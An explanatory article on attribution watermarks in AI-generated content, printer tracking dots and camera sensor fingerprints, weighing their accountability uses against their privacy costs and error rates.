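# Tracing AI-Generated Content to User Accounts: Hidden Marks, Accountability and Privacy

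## What is a per-user attribution mark?

A per-user attribution mark is a hidden signal in AI-generated content that links it to the account that produced it. The signal can be tiny changes to an image's pixels or a recording's sound, or a slight bias in a text's choice of words. People do not notice it, but software with the right secret can find it. Simpler hidden signals, which show only that content came from AI, are already common. Google has watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues report in *SynthID-Image* (2025). An attribution mark also lets the provider (the company that runs the AI system) tell one customer's output from another's.

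### From a picture to a person

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that writes standards for recording where media comes from. In an invented example from its documentation, a designer named Alice is illustrating a novel and uses an AI tool to make a picture of a flood destroying a well-known monument. Mallory posts a screenshot of the picture on social media as news, and Bob sees it there. In the original example, Bob's browser finds a watermark, and he learns that the flood never happened. Suppose instead that Bob is an investigator who wants to know who made the picture, and that Alice's tool put an attribution mark in it.

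Bob first needs a detector, the program that looks for the mark. Srinivasan (2024) points out in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that a developer can build one only for its own watermark. Bob therefore has to guess which provider's detector to use or try several. The mark must also have survived the screenshot, the platform's compression and whatever Mallory did to remove it.

If the detector finds the mark, Bob still has to read the payload, the string of bits that the mark carries. Damage to a few of those bits can leave him with nothing, or with a payload that belongs to somebody else. Even the right payload tells him little without the account table, the provider's record of which payload belongs to which account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to their operators, treats accounts as existing only at the provider, which alone can look them up. Bob therefore needs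 the provider's cooperation or a legal order, and neither will help if the provider has deleted the table.

If the provider answers, Bob learns which account the mark identifies, perhaps along with an email address, a payment card and the network addresses of past logins. Those details may lead to a device, but they may also lead to a café's wireless network, a subscription that a whole office shares, or a customer whose password somebody stole. Even if Bob finds the device, a mark alone never proves who was at the keyboard. He would need evidence from outside the picture, such as messages about it or a witness who saw who was using the laptop.

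Even if every step succeeds, Bob identifies Alice, who only illustrated a novel. The harm came from posting the picture, but an attribution mark records only which account generated it. Mallory, who posted it, never used the AI tool and so is not in the account table. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) also note in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* that the account that publishes something may not be the one that generated it, and may not belong to a verified person.

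Mallory could have done Alice more harm by altering her picture until it was defamatory. A useful mark survives small edits, so the altered picture could still have carried hers. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking for AI content, treat this as a basic conflict, since no single test can both tolerate edits and guarantee that the content is exactly what the AI system produced. They propose two tests on the same watermark, a tolerant one for detecting AI content and a strict one for assigning blame. They discuss blame for a model's owner, but the same reasoning applies to accounts. The strict test protects Alice, but it accepts only the exact output, so a platform's routine compression would make it fail.

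### Detecting a mark and reading it

Watermarks differ in how much information they carry. With a zero-bit watermark, a detector can tell only whether the mark is present. A multi-bit watermark carries a payload, which can encode the model's version or, in an attribution mark, a number that stands for an account. Both kinds depend on a secret key that determines the watermark's pattern and that the detector needs. Some schemes use separate keys for embedding, detecting and reading the watermark, but Zhao and colleagues observe that in many schemes some or all of these keys are identical.

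A typical detector computes a score for a piece of content and reports a watermark when the score passes a threshold. Its true-positive rate is the share of marked content it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of unmarked content it flags by mistake. Raising the threshold lowers both, so a true-positive rate means little unless the false-positive rate is reported with it. Gowal and colleagues set every detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1% in their comparison of image watermarks. Even at that rate, a platform that checked ten million unmarked pictures would flag about ten thousand of them.

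Reading the payload is measured separately from detecting the mark. Bit accuracy is the average share of payload bits that the software reads correctly. Code accuracy is the share of images in which it reads every bit correctly, and this is the figure that matters for naming an account. It can be much lower than bit accuracy. The version of Google's system that Gowal and colleagues tested hides 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. If each bit had a 99% chance of being read correctly, and errors were independent, all 136 would be right in only about one image in four (0.99^136 ≈ 0.25). At 99.9% per bit, the figure rises to 87%. Real errors are not independent, and designers can use some of the bits for redundancy, so that the payload can still be recovered when a few bits are misread. Still, the software can name the wrong account even when the detector is correct that a mark is present.

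Each extra bit in a payload doubles the number of accounts it can distinguish, so 30 bits are enough for just over a billion. An image can hold that many bits. Text can hold far fewer because a sentence offers fewer harmless choices than a picture does, and Zhao and colleagues put the practical limit for text at a few bits. A three-bit payload could only sort a provider's customers into eight groups.

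A zero-bit watermark carries no message, but it can still identify an account if the provider gives each account its own key. The provider tests a text or picture against every key, picks the account whose key gives the highest score, and accepts the answer only if that score also passes the key's threshold. Aremu and colleagues tried this with twelve zero-bit methods and up to sixteen simulated accounts. With sixteen, every method assigned at least 96% of outputs to the correct account, at a false-positive rate of 1% per key. This shows that the approach can work, but it is weak evidence of accuracy among millions of accounts. *Who Owns This Agent?* claims that watermarking can at best prove which model produced a text and never which account. That is true when all customers share a key and a payload. When keys or payloads differ between accounts, the mark can single out an account, although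 the provider still needs the account table to tell whose it is.

### How much detail a mark carries

A provider can choose among at least five levels of detail for a mark, and the mark does not have to identify the account. The choice affects what an investigator can learn from one picture and what a stranger can learn by comparing two.

| Level | What one mark reveals | What two matching marks reveal |
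|---|---|---|
| Provider | Which company's system made the content | Nothing about users |
| Model | Which model or version made it | Nothing about users |
| Group of accounts | Which business customer or batch of accounts it came from | Both makers belong to one group, which may hold thousands of people |
| Account | Which account made it, through the account table | One account made both, even if nobody knows whose it is |
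| Single request | Which generation produced it and, through the provider's records, which account | Both are copies of one output |

The middle row has an ordinary commercial use. Gowal and colleagues explain that when a watermarking company serves several businesses, the payload has to distinguish between them. They also list users among the things a payload can distinguish. That describes what the technology can do and is not evidence that Google numbers its individual users.

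Of the marks in the last two rows, the one for a single request is more precise, yet it can reveal less to outsiders. If a provider puts the same account number in everything Alice makes, anyone who can read payloads can see that her book illustrations and her anonymous political cartoons come from one source. The ability to tell that two pieces of content come from the same account is called linkability. If the provider instead uses a new number for each picture, only someone with access to its records can link the pictures by their marks.

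Aremu and colleagues treat how long a key lasts as a separate design choice from how finely keys divide up the users. A provider that changes Alice's key every month limits what an observer can connect across months, unless the observer also has the record of which new key replaced which old one.

### Content Credentials

Hidden signals and metadata are two common ways to record where content came from. Metadata is information that a file stores alongside the picture or sound. Content Credentials are signed metadata about a file's origin and edits, in the C2PA standard's format.

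The technical name for a Content Credential is a manifest. According to a C2PA white paper (2025), a manifest has three components. Assertions are statements about the file, for example that an AI system created it. A claim ties the assertions to whoever signs them, and a digital signature makes later tampering visible. Every manifest must include an assertion called a hard binding. For a simple image, this is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's data that changes if any of the data changes. A valid credential shows that the statements are intact and belong to this file, but C2PA says explicitly that its standard does not judge whether they are true.

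A credential also does not normally name a person. The software or hardware that did the work signs the manifest with its own private key, so the signature identifies the tool. According to C2PA, the core standard does not directly address the identity of the people involved, though optional extensions let creators attach a verified identity.

Credentials are easily lost, even when no one intends to deceive. When a social network shrinks a photograph for phone screens, it produces a new file that does not match the hash in the old manifest. Many platforms remove the manifest, often because their software does not support the standard. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, not the metadata.

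A watermark can help recover a lost manifest. The creator's software stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and hides a unique identifier in the image's pixels. Other software can later read the identifier from a stripped copy of the image and look up the matching manifest. In C2PA's example, Bob's browser recovers a credential this way. Social media platforms that do not support the standard had stripped the credential, but the watermark survived both the screenshot and the platforms' processing. If an image has no watermark, software can search with a fingerprint, a compact description computed from the image's content. Fingerprint searches return near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

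The arrangement closely resembles an attribution mark. In both, the picture contains a number, and a database records what that number refers to. However, the repository is meant to answer queries from people like Bob, whereas a company normally keeps its account table internal. C2PA leaves privacy rules to the repository operators, so what Bob can retrieve about Alice depends on which operator her software uses and what the manifest contained.

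### A number without a name

A provider can plausibly describe its mark as containing no personal information. The payload may be a request identifier, which is a number issued for one generation. Microsoft, for example, uses identifiers in its Paint program. Such a number contains no name, email address or birthday, but it can still be traced to a user, much as police can trace a number plate to a car's owner.

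The provider can connect the identifier to a person by looking up the request in its account table, and so can anyone who obtains that table through a court order or a break-in. The stored record can also identify a person without the account table. C2PA's format allows a manifest to record the inputs to a picture, including the prompt, and people put revealing details in prompts, such as a daughter's name, a street or an employer. If Alice posts the same picture under her own name and under a pseudonym, the matching identifiers also link the pseudonym to her name, even if she has cropped one copy so that they look different.

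So the identifier can be enough to find Alice without showing that she typed the prompt. The provider's logs have the same weakness as evidence, but they stay on its servers, while the mark travels with the picture.

### Two aims in conflict

Attribution marks are meant to help victims and police find people they could not otherwise identify. Srinivasan lists targeted deception, scams, non-consensual pornography and harassment among the reasons to identify AI content. In most of these cases, knowing that a picture is fake does not stop its maker from producing more. Another survey of the field, *SoK* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2024), counts user identification among the purposes of watermarking. In its formal model, the provider inserts a "user-specific message" into each output.

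Other people have good reasons to publish anonymously. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, gives the example of a photographer who documents human rights abuses and fears retribution from a hostile government. The photographer wants to show an affiliation with a news agency without revealing a name. The agency would rather not be able to identify the photographer, so that no one can compel it to do so. According to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, C2PA acknowledges in its own analysis of possible harms that use of the standard could lead to loss of control over personal information and to the enforced suppression of speech.

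A provider cannot satisfy both groups by marking only the harmful pictures, because it has to insert the mark when it generates a picture, and whether the picture does harm often depends on how someone uses it later. Alice's flood, for example, is an illustration for a novel when the provider generates it. To be able to trace the few users who cause harm, the provider therefore has to mark everyone's output and keep a record that covers all of them, which is the kind of record that Paquin's news agency would rather not have.

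## What did printer tracking dots achieve, and at what cost?

Printer tracking dots are yellow dots, each less than a millimeter across, that most color laser printers and color photocopiers add to every color page. Readers overlook them because yellow is so faint on white paper. Their arrangement encodes the machine's serial number and usually the date and time of printing. Manufacturers introduced the dots to trace counterfeiters. They could not know which customers would print forgeries, so they marked everyone's pages. AI providers face the same choice with attribution marks.

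### Forged banknotes and a quiet agreement

Xerox and Canon developed the codes in the mid-1980s, when color copiers were becoming good enough to reproduce money. In IT World Canada's *Colour laser printer technology used to track documents* (November 2004), Peter Crean, a senior research fellow at Xerox, said several countries had hesitated to let the company sell its machines, so Xerox built the first encoder in-house. The encoder, a chip close to the laser, adds the dots just before the page prints. "It's a trail back to you, like a license plate," Crean said.

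Tracking dots help police only if they can look up the codes. *Tracking dots in printers* (ohuiginn, 2016) reconstructs, from American and European government documents, how central banks and manufacturers made this possible in the 1990s. European central banks had formed a study group on color copying, which later expanded to include Japan and North America. The manufacturers, then almost all Japanese, negotiated through their trade association and proposed a "voluntary arrangement" that seems to have started in 1993. Each manufacturer sent the association a yearly list of its codes, and the association compiled the lists for law enforcement.

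Investigators received a program called BITMAP on floppy disks. They scanned a suspect banknote, and the program identified the manufacturer of the machine that had printed it. To find the individual machine, they had to ask that manufacturer, which had a designated contact person and did not charge for the answer. By 1998 the disks were going to about 23 countries.

The central banks and manufacturers did not tell the public about the dots. Patents described the technique, but people buying an office copier do not usually read patents. One of them, *Method and apparatus for detecting photocopier tracking signatures*, explains how a copier can repeat its manufacturer's code and its own serial number across a page in yellow toner.

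The marks became public knowledge in October 2004, when the Dutch news site Webwereld reported that police were using them. EDRi's *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004), a bulletin from a European digital-rights group, summarizes what followed. A spokesman for the Dutch national police confirmed that the method had worked in past investigations but would not give examples. Anonymous sources told Webwereld that the railway police were using it against a gang suspected of forging train tickets. Members of the Dutch parliament asked the economics minister to name the manufacturers involved and explain why the feature was secret.

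### Decoding a page from a copy shop

In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, set out to decode the dots. Its researchers printed test sheets at copy shops in San Francisco and examined them under a microscope. They soon found that a magnifying glass and a blue flashlight were enough, because yellow dots look black in blue light. On pages from Xerox's DocuColor machines, the dots formed a half-inch by one-inch grid, repeated over the whole printed side. The researchers could turn the grid into numbers but did not know what the numbers meant, and they worried that Xerox had encrypted them.

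A team from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) printed the same page repeatedly on one machine and noticed that the right-hand part of the grid of tracking dots stayed the same while other parts changed step by step, according to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*. The fixed part held the printer's serial number, and the changing parts held the date and time. In October 2005 the team announced in EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* that it had broken the code.

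The grid has eight rows and fifteen columns, giving 120 positions that can each hold a dot or be left blank. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains how to read it. The top row and the leftmost column are used to check for errors. The printer fills them so that every column, and every row except the top one, contains an odd number of dots. The other seven rows stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, from top to bottom. A column's value is the sum of the rows in which it has a dot.

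One of the grids that EFF published came from a DocuColor 12 at a FedEx Kinko's copy shop on Sacramento Street. Its fifth column has dots in the rows for 8 and 4, which makes 12. According to EFF's *docucolor.cgi* (2005), the group's decoding script, column 5 holds the hour. The other columns that the script interprets work the same way:

| Column | Rows with a dot | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
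| 2 | 32, 16, 2 | 50 | Minute |
| 5 | 8, 4 | 12 | Hour |
| 6 | 16, 4, 1 | 21 | Day |
| 7 | 4, 2 | 6 | Month |
| 8 | 4, 1 | 5 | Year (2005) |
| 14 | 16, 4, 1 | 21 | Serial number, first two digits |
| 13 | 4, 1 | 05 | Serial number, next two digits |
| 12 | 16, 8, 4 | 28 | Serial number, next two digits |
| 11 | 32, 16, 8, 1 | 57 | Serial number, last two digits |

Printer 21052857 produced the page at 12:50 on June 21, 2005, if its clock was right. Some models have serial numbers of only six digits, and the script prints both readings because it cannot determine which applies.

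The checking dots help catch small misreadings, which can point to a different machine. If someone overlooked the dot for 32 in column 11, the last two digits would change from 57 to 25. But that row and column would then each contain an even number of dots, so the missing dot would have to be where they cross. The script can correct one such error, but when it finds several, it warns the user and decodes the faulty grid anyway. An examiner can guard against such errors by comparing the many copies of the grid on the page.

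The checks do not prevent deliberate forgery. The code has no secret key or digital signature, so anyone who knows the layout can work out a valid grid for any serial number.

### From a serial number to a name

The Sacramento Street grid leads to a copy shop machine that any customer could use. To find out which customer printed the page, an investigator would need other evidence, such as a receipt, a camera recording or an employee's recollection.

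A printer bought for a home or office is easier to trace, provided the seller kept records. The Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting in the United States, would read the serial number and contact the manufacturer. Xerox had a customer database and shared the information, IT World Canada reported. Crean told EFF that Xerox considered each request separately and identified machines only for suspected counterfeit currency, never for pamphlets or letters. EFF replied that no law required Xerox to follow this policy.

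The Dutch ticket case shows that police can identify a printer and still not know who bought it. *Police can now trace printed materials* (John, 2005), a repost of a Webwereld story, describes two officers visiting a large distributor to find the buyer of a specific printer. The distributor's records showed only the batch in which the printer had arrived, so the officers left with sales information on about a hundred printers. The investigation was still running when the story appeared. Records linking printers to buyers are scattered among manufacturers, distributors and shops, whereas an AI provider keeps its account table in one place.

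The dots can be useful even without sales records. Seth Schoen of EFF told Tom's Hardware that, given two pages, he could tell whether they came from the same printer and which was printed first. Police who already have a suspect can print a test page on the suspect's printer and compare the serial numbers. But a stranger who doesn't know who owns a printer can also use the dots to link an anonymous leaflet to a signed letter printed on the same machine. A fixed account number in AI-generated images would let people link those images in the same way.

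### How common the dots are, and how they get lost

*Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018), from the Technical University of Dresden, is the broadest public survey of the dots. It explains that the dots are useful to investigators because they identify the individual machine, while methods that look for flaws a printer leaves by accident usually identify only the model.

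TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) reports that the team analyzed 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. Help Net Security's *Researchers release app that masks printers’ tracking dots* reports that it found dots from most of the printers, in four kinds of pattern, one of them previously unknown. Techdirt's *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots* (2018) lists grid sizes of 48, 64, 69 and 98 points. The team also released free software, DEDA, that finds and decodes a pattern automatically. These counts show how widespread the dots are, but not how often tracing them would name the wrong printer. A page without yellow dots may still be traceable, and EFF's warning about tracking codes, which Techdirt quotes, extends to printers on which EFF had found no dots.

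DEDA can also hide the code. IT World Canada warned that users cannot easily stop a printer from adding dots and will probably break the machine if they try. TU Dresden (2018) explains in its German announcement that the software instead adds dots in the empty positions of the grid, which makes the original code unrecognizable. In the DocuColor grid, for example, an extra dot turns a zero into a one, and an examiner cannot tell which dots belong to the original code. The method requires knowing where the printer puts its grid, and it does not work against kinds of marks that nobody has discovered yet.

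A color scan can preserve the dots, but blanking the empty areas of the scan removes most of them, according to Help Net Security. Errata Security (2017), a security company's blog, recommends using a black-and-white printer or scanner, or converting the image to black and white. Readers who commented on the post warned that converting to shades of gray may only turn the faint yellow dots faint gray, and that raising the contrast can make them visible again. Making every pixel either pure black or pure white is safer.

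Making a color photocopy doesn't reliably prevent tracing, since the copier is likely to add its own dots. Retyping the text removes all the dots, but it also removes the signatures and letterheads that might convince a journalist that the document is real.

### Did the dots catch Reality Winner?

Reality Winner was a contractor at a National Security Agency (NSA) facility in Georgia. In May 2017 she mailed a classified report to the news site The Intercept, which published a scan of it on June 5. Readers soon noticed yellow dots in the scan. The blog Errata Security explained how to decode them and quoted a reader who got a date and time of May 9, 2017, at 6:20, along with a serial number. Fortune (2017) reported that another person got the same result using EFF's tool. Robert Graham, who writes the blog, argued that the NSA could use these details and its printing logs to find out who had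 printed the document.

The FBI's sworn statements describe identifying Winner by other means, but many people concluded that the government had caught her through the tracking dots. The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) credited the dots with helping to "sink" her, and TU Dresden wrote that they had reportedly led to her identification and conviction.

The NSA learned of the leak on May 30, when The Intercept contacted it about the coming story. According to the FBI agent's affidavit, *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), the site gave the agency a copy of the report. The pages appeared creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out of the building. The agency found from its records that six people had printed the report. It then searched the desk computers of all six, and only Winner's showed email contact with The Intercept.

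That contact was weak evidence. The earlier affidavit by Garrick (2017), in *Application for a Search Warrant*, dates the two emails to the end of March, more than a month before the report existed. In the first, Winner apparently asked for transcripts of a podcast, and the second confirmed a subscription. Other details also pointed to her. On May 9, she had searched for the report on the agency's classified system and printed it. It was the only intelligence report she printed that month. A reporter had also told another government contractor that the documents arrived with a postmark from Augusta, Georgia, where Winner lived. When FBI agents questioned her at home on June 3, she admitted printing the report and mailing it.

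Neither affidavit mentions dots in its account of the evidence. The FBI also interviewed Winner two days before The Intercept published the scan, so the public decoding cannot have led agents to her. The NSA could still have examined the dots in its own copy, and Garrick states in both affidavits that he has not included everything he knows. Winner later pleaded guilty, so the question was never tested at trial. Sophos News (2018), which is more careful than most of the coverage, says the dots "may have been one of many clues".

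The dots could have shown investigators which printer produced the pages, and at what minute. If the six people had printed their copies at different times, that might have reduced the list to one without any search of their email, which would have been a real help if Winner had never written to The Intercept. But the dots would have led to her only through the NSA's printing log, and the log had already produced a list of six suspects without the dots. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of access records than of tracking dots.

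### How many cases are there?

Very few cases are public in any detail. In the Dutch case, the search had narrowed to a batch of a hundred printers when the story appeared, and the dots may have played no part in Winner's case. Police and the Secret Service have said the method works in counterfeiting cases, but they have not published a list of those cases or a success rate.

Records from Europol, the European Union's police agency, suggest that the dots were used much more than this. As ohuiginn found, the agency persuaded EU governments in 2003 to fund a central BITMAP database, which was to include personal data on companies and individuals. It also trained police officers, including some from Russia. By 2007 it was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros. To ohuiginn, this shows surveillance spreading beyond its original purpose. That seems right, although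 many of the documents may have been forged passports or permits, which are similar to forged money. The number of requests shows that investigators thought the dots worth checking, but it doesn't show how often they found the person they were looking for.

There is also little evidence of harm. EFF warned that a government could use the dots to identify the author of an anonymous political pamphlet without getting a court order or notifying the author, but it did not name anyone to whom this had happened. Secrecy makes the evidence of both benefit and harm hard to interpret, because successful prosecutions and abuses could both have stayed hidden.

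More recently, collectors used the dots without any police work. In January 2025, Pokémon card collectors examined supposed prototypes from 1995 and 1996 and found tracking dots with 2024 dates on many of them. The company that had certified the cards as authentic asked their owners to send them back. The dates were enough to expose the problem without tracing a serial number to a buyer.

### A system without a law

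In 2005, EFF requested the Secret Service's records on the dots under the Freedom of Information Act. Two years later the request was still "mired in bureaucracy", according to EFF's talk slides, *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (2007). EFF sent requests to ten federal agencies in all, and in December 2008 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints American banknotes, released some documents. The list of released documents includes a distribution list for the "Tracing System" and minutes of a 1998 meeting of the central banks' group. Several other items are about a different measure, anti-counterfeiting technology in Adobe's software. One item was Canton's newspaper column about the dots, *Tracking counterfeits through laser printers* (2008), which officials had been forwarding to one another. In 2012 the Secret Service named manufacturers that cooperated with it, according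 to Dave_Minsky's post on the technology site Slashdot, *FOIA Request Shows Which Printer Companies Cooperated With US Government*.

Satu Hassi, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission about the dots. Franco Frattini, the commissioner for justice, replied in January 2008 that he knew of no European or national law specifically about tracking in printers (Frattini, 2008, *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*). He wrote that the codes were not necessarily personal data, but that where they made a person identifiable, using them could violate the right to privacy and perhaps the right to data protection. He did not say that anyone had broken the law, which The Register (2008) attributes to the lack of evidence in Hassi's question that anyone was using the dots to identify individuals.

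A 2014 paper by Maya Embar and two co-authors found no law or regulation that required printer companies to track users with these dots. Schneier reproduces its abstract in *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*. Yet according to a note in Xerox's German documentation, which EFF quotes, the DocuColor 5252 has its identification system because numerous governments demanded it. EFF wondered whether those governments had threatened to restrict imports. That would fit Crean's account, in which Xerox acted because countries were hesitating to let it sell its machines.

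An informal arrangement spared the manufacturers a fight over legislation, but it left customers without rules to protect them. A statute could have limited the dots to counterfeiting cases, required a warrant before a company named a buyer, or made manufacturers disclose the dots on the box. No such statute is known to have followed in Europe or the United States. When the Dresden researchers asked manufacturers about the dots in 2018, most declined to comment, TU Dresden reports. One suggested asking Germany's central bank and an international group of central banks that fights counterfeiting, but neither could tell the researchers anything.

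## What can a camera's sensor fingerprint prove?

A sensor fingerprint, or photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), is a fixed noise pattern that a digital camera leaves in every picture it takes. The pattern comes from small manufacturing flaws in the camera's sensor, unlike printer tracking dots, which manufacturers add on purpose. Forensic examiners use it to test whether a particular camera took a particular picture.

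### Why sensors differ

Each pixel on a sensor contains a photodiode, which turns light into electric current. The photodiodes differ slightly, so the same amount of light produces a little more current at some pixels than at others. This pattern stays the same over time and differs from sensor to sensor, even between cameras of the same model.

For a single pixel, the standard model is:

I = I₀(1 + K) + noise

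Here, I is the brightness the camera records, I₀ is the brightness a perfect sensor would record, and K is the pixel's own deviation. The last term covers all other noise, most of which changes from one shot to the next. If K is 0.01, the pixel reads 1% high, so it records 202 where it should record 200, and 20.2 where it should record 20. Image files usually store whole numbers, so rounding can hide the second deviation. A pixel already at the maximum value cannot read high.

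Because K multiplies the incoming light, it shows up in ordinary daylight pictures. An earlier technique used the weak signal that pixels produce in darkness and worked only on very dark scenes. Jan Lukáš, Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan introduced the first method based on K in 2005.

### From noise to a score

An examiner first has to separate the noise from the scene. Software smooths the image I with a denoising filter F and subtracts the result from the original, leaving the residual W = I − F(I). This residual contains a faint trace of the fingerprint K, along with random noise and remnants of the scene, such as sharp edges.

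One residual is too noisy to reveal K, so the examiner combines residuals from many pictures that are known to come from the camera. Martin, Maxion and Newman (2024), in *Forensic Camera Identification*, used thirty per camera. The original method took a simple average. Its inventors, working with Mo Chen, later replaced that with a weighted one:

K̂ = Σ WᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ²

K̂ is the estimate of K, and the sums run over the pictures, separately for each pixel. If each residual is roughly IᵢK plus random noise, as the model assumes, the formula gives the value of K that minimizes the total squared error. This value is an average of the estimates from each picture, Wᵢ/Iᵢ, weighted by the square of the brightness.

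Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200 and a residual of 3 in one picture, and a brightness of 50 and a residual of −0.5 in another. Separately, the pictures give K as 1.5% and −1%. The formula gives (600 − 25) / (40,000 + 2,500), or about 1.35%, because the pixel is four times as bright in the first picture, which therefore counts sixteen times as much. Bright, out-of-focus pictures work best as references, as Butora and Bas explain in *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution* (2024). The software then subtracts the average of each row and column from the estimate to reduce patterns from the camera's circuits and color processing that other cameras may share.

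The examiner can now test a questioned picture. If the camera took it, its residual should resemble K̂ multiplied by the picture's own brightness. The software calculates the correlation between the two, then slides one across the other and calculates it again at every other position. The peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) compares the best position with the rest:

PCE = (correlation at the peak)² / (average squared correlation away from the peak)

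The usual threshold is 60, which corresponds to a peak almost eight times as high as the typical correlation elsewhere, since the square root of 60 is about 7.7. If a picture exceeds the threshold, the examiner concludes that the camera took it.

### A million pictures from Flickr

The threshold comes from a 2009 study by Goljan, Fridrich and Tomáš Filler, *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification*. They tested more than a million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, taken with 6,896 cameras covering 150 models.

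According to Martin and colleagues, the method failed to recognize 2.38% of the pictures a camera had taken (false rejections) and wrongly matched 0.0024% of the pictures it had not taken, or about one in 42,000 (false acceptances). Both errors matter to an investigator, but a false acceptance can put an innocent person in court.

### The same test on current phones

Seventeen years later, the same threshold no longer works on phones. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) tested 30 phones: ten iPhone 17 Pro Max, ten Galaxy S25 Ultra, and ten Pixel 10 Pro and Pro XL. They estimated each phone's fingerprint from 20 pictures and tested it on 20 others. They compared phones only with others of the same model and software version, which is the hardest case. Many pictures scored far above 60 against the fingerprint of a phone that had not taken them.

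The researchers then raised the threshold for each group until only 5% of the wrong comparisons passed. That is still far too many for a criminal case, but the sample was too small to measure lower rates. Even at that threshold, the standard score missed about half of the true matches on most Pixel and Samsung phones, and nearly nine in ten on some iPhones.

They correct for this by scoring the picture against the candidate phone and the other phones in the group, then subtracting the average of the other phones' scores from the candidate's. Any pattern the phones share raises all the scores, so the subtraction largely removes its effect.

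| Phone | Threshold needed for 5% false matches | True matches found, standard score | True matches found, new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 10 Pro XL | 2,051 | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Pixel 10 Pro | 2,652 | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra (three software versions) | 719 to 1,802 | 30.0% to 51.7% | 44.0% to 70.0% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max (three software versions) | 213 to 1,527 | 11.2% to 32.5% | 77.5% to 93.8% |

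The improvement shows that each phone's fingerprint is still there, under a stronger pattern that all the phones in its group share. The method is not yet ready for casework, and Loison and colleagues don't claim that it is. No group had more than six phones. The new score also assumes that the phone that took the picture is among the candidates, whereas a court usually has one suspect's phone and wants to know whether the picture came from it or from a phone nobody has examined.

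### Where the shared patterns come from

Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020) gave the first broad warning in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*. They collected about 33,000 Flickr pictures from 45 phone models and 25 camera models, most of them recent, and tested each fingerprint against pictures other people had taken with the same model. At the threshold of 60, many models did well, and the iPhone XS Max and Galaxy S9 had no false matches. But the false-match rate was 18.1% for the Galaxy S10, 28.6% for Huawei's P20 Pro and 99.2% for the Fujifilm X-T30, a camera for enthusiasts. Serial numbers in the Fujifilm pictures confirmed that they came from different cameras.

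Before saving a picture, phones now often merge several exposures, combine neighboring pixels or blur the background. Some of these steps add a pattern that is the same on every phone with the same software. On the iPhone 11 Pro, most false matches came from pictures taken in portrait mode, which blurs the background. Huawei's Mate 20 Pro produced false matches at 10 and 20 megapixels but none at its full 40, so combining pixels may be responsible. However, Iuliani and colleagues found that this explanation did not fit every phone, because another Huawei model combined pixels without producing false matches.

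They also found that raising the threshold would not solve the problem, because false matches often scored higher than the typical true match. One of the three, Marco Fontani, worked for a company that sells police a tool that uses this method, so the finding went against his employer's commercial interest.

Butora and Bas later investigated the Leica Q2, which had a false-match rate of 38%, and traced its false matches to Adobe software. They examined pictures from seven Q2 sources. Five produced false matches, and all five had metadata tags from Adobe software. Their residuals contained a pattern that repeated every 128 pixels in both directions. The researchers then ran a uniform image through Adobe's programs. Lightroom and Camera Raw, which turn a camera's raw data into finished pictures, both added the pattern just before reducing the colors from 16 bits to 8.

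Adobe told Butora and Bas that the pattern was dithering, a slight noise that prevents visible bands in smooth areas such as skies. Dithering should be random, but since at least 2014 Adobe's code had started its random-number generator from the same seed every time, so every customer's pictures received nearly the same noise. The noise acted as an unintended watermark for Adobe's software, and examiners were mistaking it for evidence of a particular camera. When Butora and Bas removed the pattern before estimating the fingerprints, the Leica's false matches disappeared, and the method still found 92% to 95% of the true ones. Two Nikon models with high false-match rates did not show the pattern, and their errors remain unexplained.

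Samsung phones have a different problem. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025), in *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, found a diagonal pattern in versions of the Galaxy S9 and S10 sold outside the United States. The pattern is so strong that one phone's fingerprint matches pictures from all the others. Newer S models seem free of it, but the mid-range Galaxy A56, released in 2025, has a similar one. The pattern cannot explain the Galaxy S10 result in the earlier Flickr test, which used American versions with a different chip.

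A good workaround exists for the expensive models, which can save raw pictures that skip the processing that adds the pattern. With a fingerprint from raw pictures, Vázquez-Padín and colleagues got no false matches at the threshold of 60 and recognized 94% of the pictures from their own S10. But the examiner needs the phone itself to take raw pictures, and the mid-range models can't save them.

### Why the old error rate misled

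The rate of one wrong match in 42,000 accurately described the pictures in the 2009 test, but it was a poor guide to any particular case because the risk varies widely between models. An average over 150 models can look excellent even when one model fails almost every time. In the later test, the Galaxy S10's rate was more than 7,000 times the published rate. Further tests had seemed to confirm the low rate, but they mostly used phones that were several years old.

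Testing more pictures may not expose the newer errors, because a pattern that two phones share can produce a false match in every picture. An examiner who tested ten pictures could get ten false matches and become more confident in the wrong answer. If false matches came from random noise, ten in a row would be extremely unlikely.

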